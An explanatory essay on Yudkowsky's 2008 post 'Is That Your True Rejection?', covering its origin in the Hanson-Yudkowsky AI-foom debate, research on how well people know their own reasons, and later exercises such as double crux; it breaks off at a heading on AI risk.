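# Yudkowsky's "Is That Your True Rejection?" and its use in debates about AI risk

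## The 2008 post and what it argues

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* is a short blog post from December 2008 about the reasons people give for not believing something. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, argued that the reason a person gives (the stated objection) is often not what made them disbelieve (the true rejection), so even a thorough answer to the stated objection may not change their mind. His main example was his own experience of telling people that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and hearing in reply that he had no PhD. Readers began asking the title's question of themselves and their opponents, and people on both sides of the debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe have since used it on each other.

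### The debate around the post

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that began in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts later moved to LessWrong, the community site he launched in February 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. In late 2008, the two argued on Overcoming Bias about the future of AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

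Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could go from being unnoticed to being able to take over the world, and Hanson doubted it. Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its own tools to improve those tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to make an investor believe in such a plan. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968 and worked for years on tools for building better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why anyone should expect more from a small team of AI minds when a team with that much of a head start had taken over nothing.

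By 5 December Hanson and Yudkowsky had moved on to what to do about the danger. Hanson wrote that if every AI project agreed the problem was very serious, they would all take roughly the right amount of care. Yudkowsky answered that care would not be enough, because somebody first had to work out how an AI could modify itself a billion times without altering its goals. He called this a challenge of technical knowledge "stripped of all social aspects". Hanson asked why it would not be enough to convince other people that the problem was that hard, since many of them would then work on it too. He added that Yudkowsky's strategy of avoiding standard credentials was "about the worst case for convincing a wide audience". Hanson himself had taken a doctorate in 1997, in his late thirties, so that his theories would reach more people.

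Yudkowsky's post is dated the next day. It covers the same subject as Hanson's comment and is the next chapter in the book, but the book gives no date for the comment, so the post may not have been a reply to it.

### From "science fiction" to "he has no PhD"

The post begins with a person who rejects one of Yudkowsky's "transhumanist-side" beliefs, his views on how technology might carry the world far beyond present human limits. Examples include superintelligence and "Friendly AI", his name for an AI whose goals are good for people. When asked why, the person says there is no reason to believe a man without a PhD. A bystander then advises Yudkowsky to get one. He writes that there are good and bad reasons to get a PhD, and that this is one of the bad ones.

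Yudkowsky argues that the hearer first matches the idea to a familiar category, such as "science fiction", "strange weird idea", "end-of-the-world cult" or "overenthusiastic youth", and rejects it immediately, before any reasoning in words. The hearer looks for a justification only when someone asks "Why not?" The missing PhD sounds like one, so the hearer stops looking.

Yudkowsky uses "true reason" to mean whatever turned the hearer against the idea, "as a matter of historical fact", at the moment they first rejected it. This may not be the best reason anyone could give against the idea. A person can therefore have a silly true rejection and an excellent stated objection, or the reverse, and in either case the history of the disbelief does not settle whether the idea is correct.

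Yudkowsky gives two reasons for thinking that his lack of a PhD was not decisive. First, he also lacks a PhD when he writes about human rationality, and nobody brings it up there. Second, he predicts that if he had the degree, the same hearer would have the same first reaction and find another objection, such as that lots of people have PhDs and he should come back with a tenured post at a major university. He thinks tenure would not be enough either, because people do not believe a Harvard professor who says weird things. (Older versions of the post add that a Harvard professor would at least get more press, since reporters who disbelieved the idea would still find it newsworthy that such a person held it.) He suspects that credentials alone start to outweigh the first impression at about the level of a Nobel laureate ("If that") when the hearer is a stranger who knows neither the speaker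 nor the field and to whom the claim sounds wrong.

The comparison with Yudkowsky's rationality writing is weaker than it looks. Commenters on his post pointed out that readers can try advice about reasoning and see whether it helps, but nobody can try out a forecast about superintelligence. It is therefore sensible to ask for a forecaster's qualifications, even if one wouldn't ask for those of someone giving advice about reasoning. Some commenters also thought the demand for a PhD had more merit than Yudkowsky allowed. Scientists in training build models that fit all the data, test them, and watch most of them fail, which makes them slower to extrapolate. "Come back when you have a PhD" may then mean something like "by then you will have better ideas, or will have dropped this one", which would make the stated objection a real one, badly expressed. Hanson replied that there need not be just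 one true objection.

### Doing what the doubters asked

Looking at people who did meet the demand gives a rough check on the prediction. Yudkowsky's first case is Eric Drexler, the engineer known for his vision of molecular nanotechnology, or building things molecule by molecule. People asked Drexler for the technical details, or told him to come back with a PhD. He spent six years writing up the details and got the PhD under Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Yudkowsky writes that he never heard of the people who had asked for this changing their minds about molecular nanotechnology afterward.

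This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky names none of the doubters, and anyone who quietly changed their mind had no reason to tell him. One commenter also disputed that Drexler had given the critics what they wanted. The commenter said Drexler's book *Nanosystems* shows that elaborate molecular structures are possible under certain computational models, but does not address how to synthesize them, which is what a chemist would ask. If so, the chemists' demand for details may have been sincere and still unmet.

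A second case concerns Yudkowsky's own employer. The current LessWrong text omits it, but it appears in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky and in another web edition of *Is That Your True Rejection?*, so it was probably cut in a later revision. In 2008 the employer was called the Singularity Institute; the book uses its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some people told the institute that they would not support an organization that developed no code. It took up OpenCog, an open-source AI project, and Yudkowsky writes that "nothing changes". Others objected that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials. The institute made Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a doctorate, its director of research, and again nothing changed. Its association with famous people did seem to raise its credibility. They included the investor Peter Thiel, who gave it money, and the inventor and futurist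 Ray Kurzweil, who sat on its board.

The two trials overlap. A university profile from about that time, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, lists Goertzel as both the institute's director of research and the originator of OpenCog, so his arrival largely met both demands. But Goertzel disagreed with the institute's arguments about the need for Friendly AI, so a doubter who wanted to know whether qualified people found Yudkowsky's ideas sound would have learned little from his appointment. It is also hard to say how much of the famous backers' effect came from their fame, since large donations also pay for staff and events. Thiel provided $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute had raised over the previous year, according to notes on its finances held by Open Philanthropy (2011), a grantmaking organization.

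In a postscript, which the book also keeps, Yudkowsky says that the post is not really about PhDs. He adds that if credentials mattered strategically, recruiting an academic who already had high status would make more sense than spending years earning a low or moderate status himself. He then offers to do a PhD in analytic philosophy, on a theory of decision problems that he has already worked out, if any professor will let him simply write and defend a thesis.

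Yudkowsky extends the lesson to business. A venture capitalist turns down a young company and says, "If only your sales were growing a little faster!" A customer likes the product but complains that it lacks feature X. In either case, the stated objection may not be the true rejection. Fixing the fault "may or may not change anything", so he advises the founder to think hard before putting huge effort into it.

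Yudkowsky defines a true rejection by what originally caused it, but his examples concern whether the person would change their mind if the stated fault were gone. A founder, for instance, cares less about what first put an investor off than about whether faster sales would bring in the money. The original cause and the present obstacle can differ. An investor might dislike a pitch at sight because it resembles a dozen failed ones, then read the accounts and find a serious problem. The resemblance caused the rejection, but the problem in the accounts may now be what prevents the investment. People who have used the phrase since have mostly meant the objection whose removal would change the person's mind.

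### The sources of a lasting disagreement

The last part of the post turns from strangers to people who are both trying hard to be rational. Yudkowsky and Hanson both believed that two such people should not "agree to disagree", a view they took from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. As Cowen and Hanson explain in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), if two people would believe the same things given the same information, and each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on, then their opinions must be identical, because an opinion sums up everything its holder knows. If John thinks a passing car was six years old and Mary thinks it was three, each should treat the other's estimate as evidence from another observer and keep revising until they agree.

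Yudkowsky infers from this that when a disagreement between two rationalists survives the first exchange, its true sources are probably "either hard to communicate, or hard to expose". If both had been able to state their reasons, they would have settled the matter at the first meeting. He lists nine possible sources without sorting them into these two kinds, but the list runs roughly from those that are hard to communicate to those that are hard to expose.

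Some sources of disagreement are hard to communicate. A person may rely on well-supported science or mathematics that few people know, or there may be a long inferential distance, with many steps of argument between what the listener already accepts and the claim. A person may also rely on an intuition that is hard to put into words, perhaps because it comes from a particular mental picture, or on patterns they have learned to see from experience. Another source is the general outlook of a person's profession, and Yudkowsky allows that the profession may have had good reason for it. Habits of thought roughly fit this group too, though people are often unaware of them. The remaining three sources are embarrassing to admit: an emotional commitment to a particular outcome, fear that someone will expose a past mistake, and deep self-deception for the sake of pride or some other personal benefit.

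Pattern recognition thus appears twice in the post. At the start, a hearer uses it to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and in the list it is among the respectable sources of disagreement. Yudkowsky does not comment on this, but it matters for how one uses the idea, because finding that a true rejection came from a pattern does not show that the rejection is wrong. An engineer who has watched many grand schemes collapse may be right to doubt the newest one even without being able to say what is wrong with it.

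There is also some tension between the list and the theorem. One commenter objected that none of the nine sources could explain why Yudkowsky and Hanson still disagreed, since by Aumann's result they should agree after a few rounds of exchanging estimates, without sharing their reasons. This is correct for ideal reasoners, but real people give a bare opinion much less weight than the theorem requires. Cowen and Hanson tentatively attribute this to each person's assumption that he reasons better than others, which people would condemn in anyone else but fail to notice in themselves. That explanation is close to the last item on Yudkowsky's list.

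Yudkowsky says both parties should first ask themselves, "Is this my true rejection?", which makes things easier for the other person. Each may then ask the other, but humbly, and only if there is some productive way to pursue the answer. He suggests asking whether the simple reason someone gave is their true rejection, or whether the rejection comes from a certain intuition or from the outlook of their profession. A person could admit to any of these without shame. He leaves the more embarrassing possibilities to the other person's conscience because, in his experience, a conversation can go downhill very fast once one party starts to psychoanalyze the other in public. Someone who follows this rule may never hear about pride or fear, even when that is the true reason, and has to rely on the other person to have asked themselves the question and answered honestly. Yudkowsky soon put the question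 to Hanson himself.

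## Does answering the stated objection reveal the real one?

Yudkowsky argues that if Drexler's PhD did not win over the people who had asked for it, his lack of one was probably not their real reason for rejecting his ideas. Whether that follows depends on what "true rejection" means and whether a person can have more than one.

### Two meanings of "true rejection"

For Yudkowsky, a person's true rejection is whatever first caused their disbelief. *Crux*, a later reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as the person's "crux for rejecting a view". A crux is any belief that the person could not give up without also giving up the view. An objection is not a true rejection if the critic "would still reject the view even if the objection was fully addressed". The entry cites Yudkowsky's post as its source, but its definition does not mention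 what first caused the disbelief.

An investor might dislike a pitch because it resembles failed ones, then later find a serious problem in the accounts. His true rejection is still the resemblance by Yudkowsky's definition, but it is the problem in the accounts by the EA Forum's. If he cites the accounts when the founder asks, he is giving the reason that now matters most, even though it played no part in his first reaction.

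Failing to change someone's mind by answering an objection is therefore weak evidence about how the disbelief began. A founder who redesigned the pitch and saw no effect on this investor would be wrong to conclude that the resemblance had never mattered. Drexler's doubters had six years to find better reasons than the ones they started with, so their later silence is poor evidence about their first reaction. The two meanings of "true rejection" are closest when a stranger has only just heard the idea, as in Yudkowsky's story about his missing PhD. Even then, asking what would change the stranger's mind identifies the original cause only if there was a single one.

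### Several objections at once

Hanson doubted that there is always a single true objection because many factors can together produce an estimate. In an example with invented numbers, a listener gives a claim odds of 1 to 99, or a 1% chance, and will say she accepts it once she thinks it more likely than not. A PhD for the speaker would multiply the odds by 3, a technical write-up by 5, and an endorsement from a recognized expert by 10. If the three are independent, each multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever else she has learned, so their combined effect is the product of the three factors.

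| What the listener has been given | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| PhD | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Write-up | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Endorsement | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| PhD and write-up | 15 to 99 | 13% |
| PhD and endorsement | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| Write-up and endorsement | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| All three | 150 to 99 | 60% |

Every row but the last looks the same to a speaker who hears only "yes" or "no". The PhD alone triples the listener's belief, but she still truthfully says that she does not believe the claim. Drexler supplied a PhD and a write-up, which would take this listener to 13%, so he would have heard "nothing changed" even from people who had meant both demands sincerely. A speaker could tell a sincere objection from an excuse by asking for the listener's probability before and after answering it, since the probability should rise a little only if the objection was sincere.

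The same PhD raises a listener who already has the write-up and the expert's endorsement from 34% to 60%, which is enough to change her mind. So whether the missing degree is her true rejection, in the EA Forum's sense, depends on what other evidence she has. These figures also generously assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. An expert may endorse the claim because of the write-up, and then the listener should not count both in full. If those two together multiplied the odds by 20 instead of 50, all three would bring her only to 38%.

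A later commenter pointed out that several objections may each be decisive. Suppose a different investor funds only companies that have a patent, a second founder and rising sales, and meets a founder whose company has none of them. If the founder fixes the sales, the investor is no more interested than before. The investor may have three true rejections on the causal definition, but he has none on the other, taking the objections one at a time, because removing any one of them leaves the refusal in place. Gregory Lewis, who writes on the EA Forum, has since argued that single cruxes are rare. The founder would learn more by asking, "If sales were growing, would you invest?" An honest investor would say no and name the other two conditions.

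Yudkowsky's advice to think hard before putting huge effort into fixing a stated fault still holds. If there are several obstacles, the effort of fixing one is worthwhile only if the others will disappear too. But if a founder fixes the fault and the objector's mind doesn't change, the founder cannot infer that the stated objection was an excuse.

### What the other objections leave standing

The commenter poke complained that *Nanosystems* leaves out synthesis. If poke is right, Drexler's case does not show that the doubters' real reasons differed from their stated ones. It still shows how a person can do what critics literally asked and miss what they wanted. It would have taken less work to ask a chemist which detail was missing, and what the chemist would conclude if someone supplied it.

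The commenters' point that training might have changed Yudkowsky's beliefs also counts against his thought experiment, which gives him a degree but leaves his ideas unchanged. If training led two-thirds of people with a mistaken idea of this kind to abandon it, and nobody with a sound one, a sound idea would be three times as likely to survive the training. That would justify the factor of 3 in the table. So a listener who asks for a PhD may have good reason to. The argument does not support the advice to get a degree "so that people will listen to you", because if the speaker is determined to keep his ideas whatever he learns, their survival is no evidence for them.

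The objection from Aumann's theorem is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose two ideal reasoners both start at 50% on a claim. One has private evidence that favors it by 4 to 1, so she announces 80%. The other has private evidence against it by 2 to 1, so he announces 33%. If each knows that the other started at 50%, reasons correctly and has separate evidence, each can use the other's number to work out how strong the other's evidence is. Both then arrive at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, without saying what their evidence was.

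An intuition that is hard to put into words would therefore not stop two such people from agreeing. Yudkowsky's list still helps explain why real people, who give less weight to an opinion stated without reasons, fail to persuade or trust one another.

### Experiments on the reasons people give

Yudkowsky cites no experiments to support his account of how a hearer rejects an idea first and finds a justification afterward, but psychologists had by then been studying such after-the-fact reasons for three decades.

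Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by remembering how they reached it. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

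Another of their experiments is closer to the story about the PhD. People watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most people who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said the features had made them like the teacher less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features irritating. Someone who dislikes an idea and blames the speaker's credentials could be making the same mistake.

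Nisbett also ran a study with Nancy Bellows in which women read a woman's application to be a counselor at a crisis center. Versions of the file differed in five ways, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials, whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how much each factor had influenced them. The researchers could measure the actual influence by comparing ratings between versions.

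The readers' reports correlated 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match) with the actual effects on their ratings of the applicant's intelligence. The correlation was 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, 0.11 for how flexible, and −0.31 for how much they liked her. A separate group, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would affect them. Their guesses correlated between 0.77 and 0.99 with the readers' reports and were about as accurate.

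Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common knowledge about what influences people. Everyone knows that academic credentials make a person seem intelligent, so both groups could correctly judge this influence. This helps explain why "he has no PhD" comes readily to mind as a justification, whether or not it affected the judgment. The same knowledge will often make the justification correct when credentials do guide the judgment. Critics who reanalyzed the data objected to the statistical tests and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

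Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted the effects no better than their participants did. They allowed that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also thought it possible that an influence such as position was necessary for a response without being its main cause, in which case people who named something else were sometimes right.

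*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, goes further and argues that skeptics have confused knowing how one decided with knowing what caused the process of deciding, and that only the first is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the knit of the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed better. This defense does little to show that people can identify their true rejections in Yudkowsky's sense, because he is asking about causes.

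### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings study showed that the group was wrong about the effect of position, but not which individuals had chosen because of it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

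People noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in at most 26% when switches they reported only afterward are included. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had been handed, such as citing a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so the real choice sometimes still influenced the explanation. Independent raters found explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

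Johansson and Hall's group called this "choice blindness" and presented it as a way to continue research that others had dropped. Their 2006 paper, *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental program was carrying it on. The effect extends beyond faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, describes the same trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. By 2014, researchers had replicated the effect in a variety of domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

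Moral opinions resemble objections to ideas more closely than preferences for faces do. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as government surveillance of e-mail. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, and the experimenter asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

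These experiments show that people can give a fluent and confident reason that had nothing to do with the choice it explains. They do not show that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false, because the participants were explaining choices they had not made. The moral survey also gives some reason to trust considered opinions. People corrected nearly half of the reversals, and did so more often when their original rating was stronger. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current controversies than on abstract principles. But people still missed about 31% of the reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale.

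### When every objection has an answer

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a report from the psychology department at Lund, comes closest to Yudkowsky's situation, in which someone answers the objections and the rejection remains. In its best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once, by mutual consent and with two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. At first, 80% of participants said this was not OK. An interviewer then challenged their reasons. The story already ruled out some objections, such as inbreeding. By the end, the share who said it was OK had risen only from 20% to 32%, and some people were left saying that they just knew it was wrong.

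Haidt's group called this state "moral dumbfounding" and took it as a sign that the judgment comes from intuition and the reasons come later. In a second experiment, which they did not publish in full, half of the participants did an attention task at the same time. They were dumbfounded more often, but their judgments did not change and they were no harder or easier to persuade. One would expect this if the extra task interfered with finding reasons and the judgment did not depend on them.

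The evidence for dumbfounding is thinner than its influence suggests. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis from the University of Limerick, found that the direct evidence came from this one study. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) also challenged how the study was interpreted. Readers who are told that nobody came to harm may not believe it, or may think that the siblings took a reckless risk even if it turned out well. Their objection about harm then remains when the interviewer considers it answered, much as the chemists' objection may have remained after *Nanosystems*. When Royzman and colleagues excluded people who had such a supporting reason, 14 were left, of whom 3 disapproved. That is too few to show how common real dumbfounding is, but it suggests that many people who seem to have run out of reasons still have some.

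### Reasons people have attended to

The best recent evidence that people can know their own reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. In three of these, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. The options differed in nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

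The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, so they had only to name it. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. In the remaining two studies, observers saw all of another person's choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly. They did worse than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. This is the advantage over outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had failed to find. The results for homes also surprised specialists, as 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

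The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and listed every feature that could matter. The stockings shoppers had no such warning, and were influenced by something nobody would think to consider. A critic who has spent months weighing the arguments about an idea is in some ways more like the person choosing a home, and may be able to say quite accurately which points count most, but may still not know why the idea seemed absurd on first hearing. None of these researchers ran the direct test of Yudkowsky's prediction, which would be to find people with a considered objection to an unfamiliar idea, answer it to their satisfaction and measure how far their belief moved.

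## From the question to crux-finding and double crux

Readers of Yudkowsky's post built exercises around its question. These come closer to that test because people say in advance what they will do if their objection goes away. Participants doubt their own reasons, whereas Yudkowsky's story is mainly about doubting the reasons other people give. In double crux, two people who disagree both doubt their own reasons at the same time.

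### Putting the question to oneself

The first exercise appeared within four months of Yudkowsky's post. In 2009 Scott Alexander, a blogger who then wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, described asking a friend whether a doctor should kill a healthy traveler and use his organs to save ten patients. The friend objected that the organs would not be compatible. Alexander asked what the friend would do if the organs were compatible, and the friend mumbled something about counterfactuals and refused to answer.

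Alexander marked his post as related to Yudkowsky's and called the technique "the least convenient possible world". A person imagines that every fact that would let them avoid an argument's conclusion is false, then checks whether they still reject the argument. LessWrong's wiki entry *Least convenient possible world* recommends this as a guard against rationalization and links to another edition of Yudkowsky's post.

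In one of Alexander's examples, someone hears an argument for giving almost all their money to the poor and objects that corrupt warlords would take it. If that is their true rejection, the next step is to find a poor country without warlords and donate there. If they would still rather buy a television, they had another reason for refusing. Imagining that an objection has been answered takes a minute, while Drexler needed six years to find out what happened when he met his critics' demands. But the technique relies on people predicting their own reactions correctly, and the readers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were often wrong even about reactions they had just had.

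In June 2011 a LessWrong member called Alicorn replaced the imagined test with a real one, crediting the idea to Yudkowsky's post. *The True Rejection Challenge* asks participants to name something they don't do but wish they did, or are told they should, such as exercising. They then list every reason that would be enough by itself to stop them, and promise to try the thing at least once if anyone finds a way to do it that avoids all the listed problems.

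The complete list deals with one weakness of the original question by letting a person with three decisive reasons give all three. The promise gives them a reason to be careful about what they write. But it can also backfire, as one participant pointed out, because someone who dreads the activity will keep adding problems until the list is enough to keep them from ever having to do it.

The discussions show how hard it is to tell an excuse from a real obstacle. One man wanted to cut his computer gaming from 15 to 20 hours a week to under two, and gave five reasons why he had not. Other members suggested games that play themselves, video calls with old friends and software that blocks websites, all of which he had already tried. When someone told him to uninstall Flash, the software that ran many browser games, he said he would only switch to text games. Another member thought he was dismissing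 this too quickly, because text games would be less tempting. He may have been protecting his habit, or he may have understood it better than the people advising him.

A 2023 version turned the challenge into a group activity for meetups. Participants write their lists in five minutes and put them where everyone can see them. They win if they find a workable way to do the thing, and get half a win if they try a suggestion and discover a reason they had not listed. They lose if a suggestion avoids every listed reason and they still won't try it. The half win was a useful addition because it lets people admit that their first list was wrong.

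One commenter doubted that anyone could word a rejection precisely enough. A skeptic might promise to believe in miracles if a reputable scientific journal reported that prayer had regrown a leg, and then be shown such a report from 1880. The organizer agreed that this could happen and recommended playing among friends, with subjects like jogging or broccoli. These subjects are less likely to start a fight, and people soon find out whether a suggestion works.

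### Double crux and where it came from

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills at workshops, developed double crux for disagreements between two people. Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, described the method in an essay that appeared on CFAR's website and, in January 2017, on LessWrong. In his example, two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement that they disagree about and that both of their views on uniforms depend on. That statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

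In double crux, each person is responsible for finding their own crux and telling the other, whereas Yudkowsky's speaker has to guess whether the hearer's objection is sincere. Sabien argues that people who are trying to win have reason to hide their crux, and may bury it among eleven other points so that their opponent wastes time on the wrong ones.

The method also puts less weight on how someone came to hold a belief. When asking "why?" produces no good answer, Sabien recommends looking forward instead. A supporter of school uniforms who cannot say where the belief came from can describe the better school they expect uniforms to produce, and may find a crux in that description even if it isn't what first persuaded them.

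There is little evidence that double crux descends from Yudkowsky's post. Sabien's essay credits experiments by Julia Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Andrew Critch, Eli Tyre, Anna Salamon and others, and does not mention the post. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, recommends further reading on Aumann's theorem and on why people become defensive when someone challenges their beliefs, but doesn't list the post either. The EA Forum's reference page and LessWrong's entry on cruxes do connect the two, but other people wrote them. The LessWrong entry's editors disagreed about whether the word "crux" came from double crux or was already in use.

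The least convenient possible world and the True Rejection Challenge therefore have a documented link to the post, while double crux only resembles it and shares its starting point, Aumann's theorem. CFAR's instructors also spent time with people who knew Yudkowsky's writing, so some influence is likely, but Sabien doesn't claim any in either account.

### The five steps

The handbook's main example is a person who supports school dress codes because they reduce distraction and weaken class divisions. Suppose this person is a parent arguing with a teacher who opposes dress codes.

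1. They find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%, as well as a yes against a no.
2. They make it specific by defining their terms and choosing a test case, such as whether one particular school should adopt a dress code next year.
3. They look for a double crux. Each lists what would change their mind, and they compare lists. The question "Should schools have dress codes?" might become "Do dress codes affect student focus?", which is easier to research.
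4. They "resonate", which means imagining the answer going each way and noticing any hesitation. If the parent pictures solid evidence that dress codes do nothing for focus and still wants one, focus was not the crux.
5. They repeat the process, often moving to a more basic statement underneath the one they found.

According to Sabien, the two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts. In this case, they might agree that the school should have a dress code if it improves focus and shouldn't if it doesn't.

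Yudkowsky's problem can return when they check the evidence. If it shows that dress codes have neither of the claimed benefits, the handbook says the supporter may well give up the belief or else discover "other unstated reasons" for it. Two people may also definitively settle whether their statement is true, and one of them may then find that their view hasn't changed. The handbook describes this as progress because they now understand each other better.

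It is also better evidence than the story about Drexler, because the parent has said that focus would settle the matter, while Drexler's critics never said that a PhD would be enough. If focus does not settle it, the parent was wrong about their own reasons, though neither of them yet knows the real ones.

The fourth step should catch such mistakes early, but it relies on the same self-knowledge that produced them. In the experiments on homes and movies, people who had paid attention to their choices could report their reasons fairly well. Nobody had tested whether imagining evidence gives similar access to the reasons behind an opinion, and according to the handbook, double crux has "yet to receive formal study".

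### How often is there a crux to find?

Lewis published the most thorough criticism of double crux in 2017. He argued that reasonable people usually base their view on a difficult subject on many considerations, so a single crux is rare and a shared one much rarer. For example, an atheist who came to think that evil was no evidence against God would probably still be an atheist, and a believer who came to think it was strong evidence might still believe.

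Even when both people have a crux, it may not be the same one. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. He expected to change his own mind if he lost, but saw no reason why Shulman should do the same if Shulman lost. He added that two people can agree that a consideration matters but disagree about how much. Moving from 51% to 49% confidence would count as changing sides, yet the difference between 51% and near certainty usually matters more.

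He recommended what he had seen good philosophers do. Each person offers the considerations that most affect their confidence, and together they rank these by how much a change in each would shift either person's confidence. They discuss the list in order, moving on when an item stops being productive. If one of them has missed something important, reading about it is often a better use of time than more discussion. This procedure does not require a crux, and it works when the two people care about different things.

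Lewis also proposed a numerical test. If giving up a crux would make someone give up a belief, they should be at least as confident of the crux as of the belief. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and says her crux is that it would cause a recession, which she thinks is 60% likely. She allows a 40% chance that there will be no recession, so if that is her crux, she should allow at least a 40% chance that the tax rise would not be bad. Lewis offered 5-to-1 odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break this rule.

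The rule is too strict if "changing my mind" means falling below 50% rather than to zero. Suppose the woman would be certain that the tax rise was bad if it caused a recession, and 40% sure if it did not. Her overall confidence is then 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 40% = 76%, which is above 60% even though her side depends on whether there would be a recession. But Lewis's own example fails this looser test too. To be 90% sure overall, she would have to be at least 75% sure that the tax rise was bad even without a recession, so proving that there would be none would leave her opposed.

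Tyre, who was then doing most of CFAR's work on double crux, broadly agreed with Lewis but thought that cruxes were more common than he allowed, because many reasons can depend on one background assumption. For example, Tyre believes that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and general trust in science. Learning that he was on the moon would make these reasons irrelevant without refuting any of them. In a more realistic example, someone accepts every argument about the damage from global warming but doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they expect things to get so bad that only large-scale engineering of the climate will help.

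Tyre's example passes even Lewis's strict test, since he is surer that he is on Earth than he is of any measurement he has made. It also shows why such cruxes are hard to find. People rarely list what they take for granted, and the person in the climate example had not quite realized what their view depended on. Someone else had to notice that the usual arguments were having no effect.

*A taxonomy of Cruxes*, also by Tyre, treats two claims as a single "conjunctive" crux when a person would change their mind only if both turned out to be wrong. Tyre warns that there is probably something simpler behind a list of ten. He also separates causal cruxes, found by asking what led to the belief, from evidential cruxes, found by asking what observation would overturn it. For example, a man who thought advertising destroys value said he would reconsider if beer commercials turned out not to destroy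 it. The commercials had not caused his belief but were the case he was surest of. This distinction is close to the one between the two meanings of "true rejection", except that Tyre calls an original cause a crux only if giving it up would still change the person's mind.

In a later comment on the handbook chapter, a CFAR instructor, apparently Sabien, estimated that a belief has a real crux "maybe … a third of the time". Another commenter worked out that if this held independently for two people, both would have a crux about 10% of the time, and they would share the same one perhaps 5% of the time. The instructor replied that 5% sounded about right, and that CFAR had come to teach "the spirit of double crux" more than the literal search.

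These are impressions from teaching, and people may invent a crux to please the teacher. The instructor accepted this but claimed to have allowed for it, partly by remembering times when the evidence came in and their own view did not change as expected. In workshop data that came up during Lewis's exchange with CFAR, about half of participants reported finding a double crux. Some of the gap between half and 5% may come from the disagreements people chose to practice on, but the gap also suggests that participants often called a consideration a double crux when it was merely important.

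### A test on AI risk

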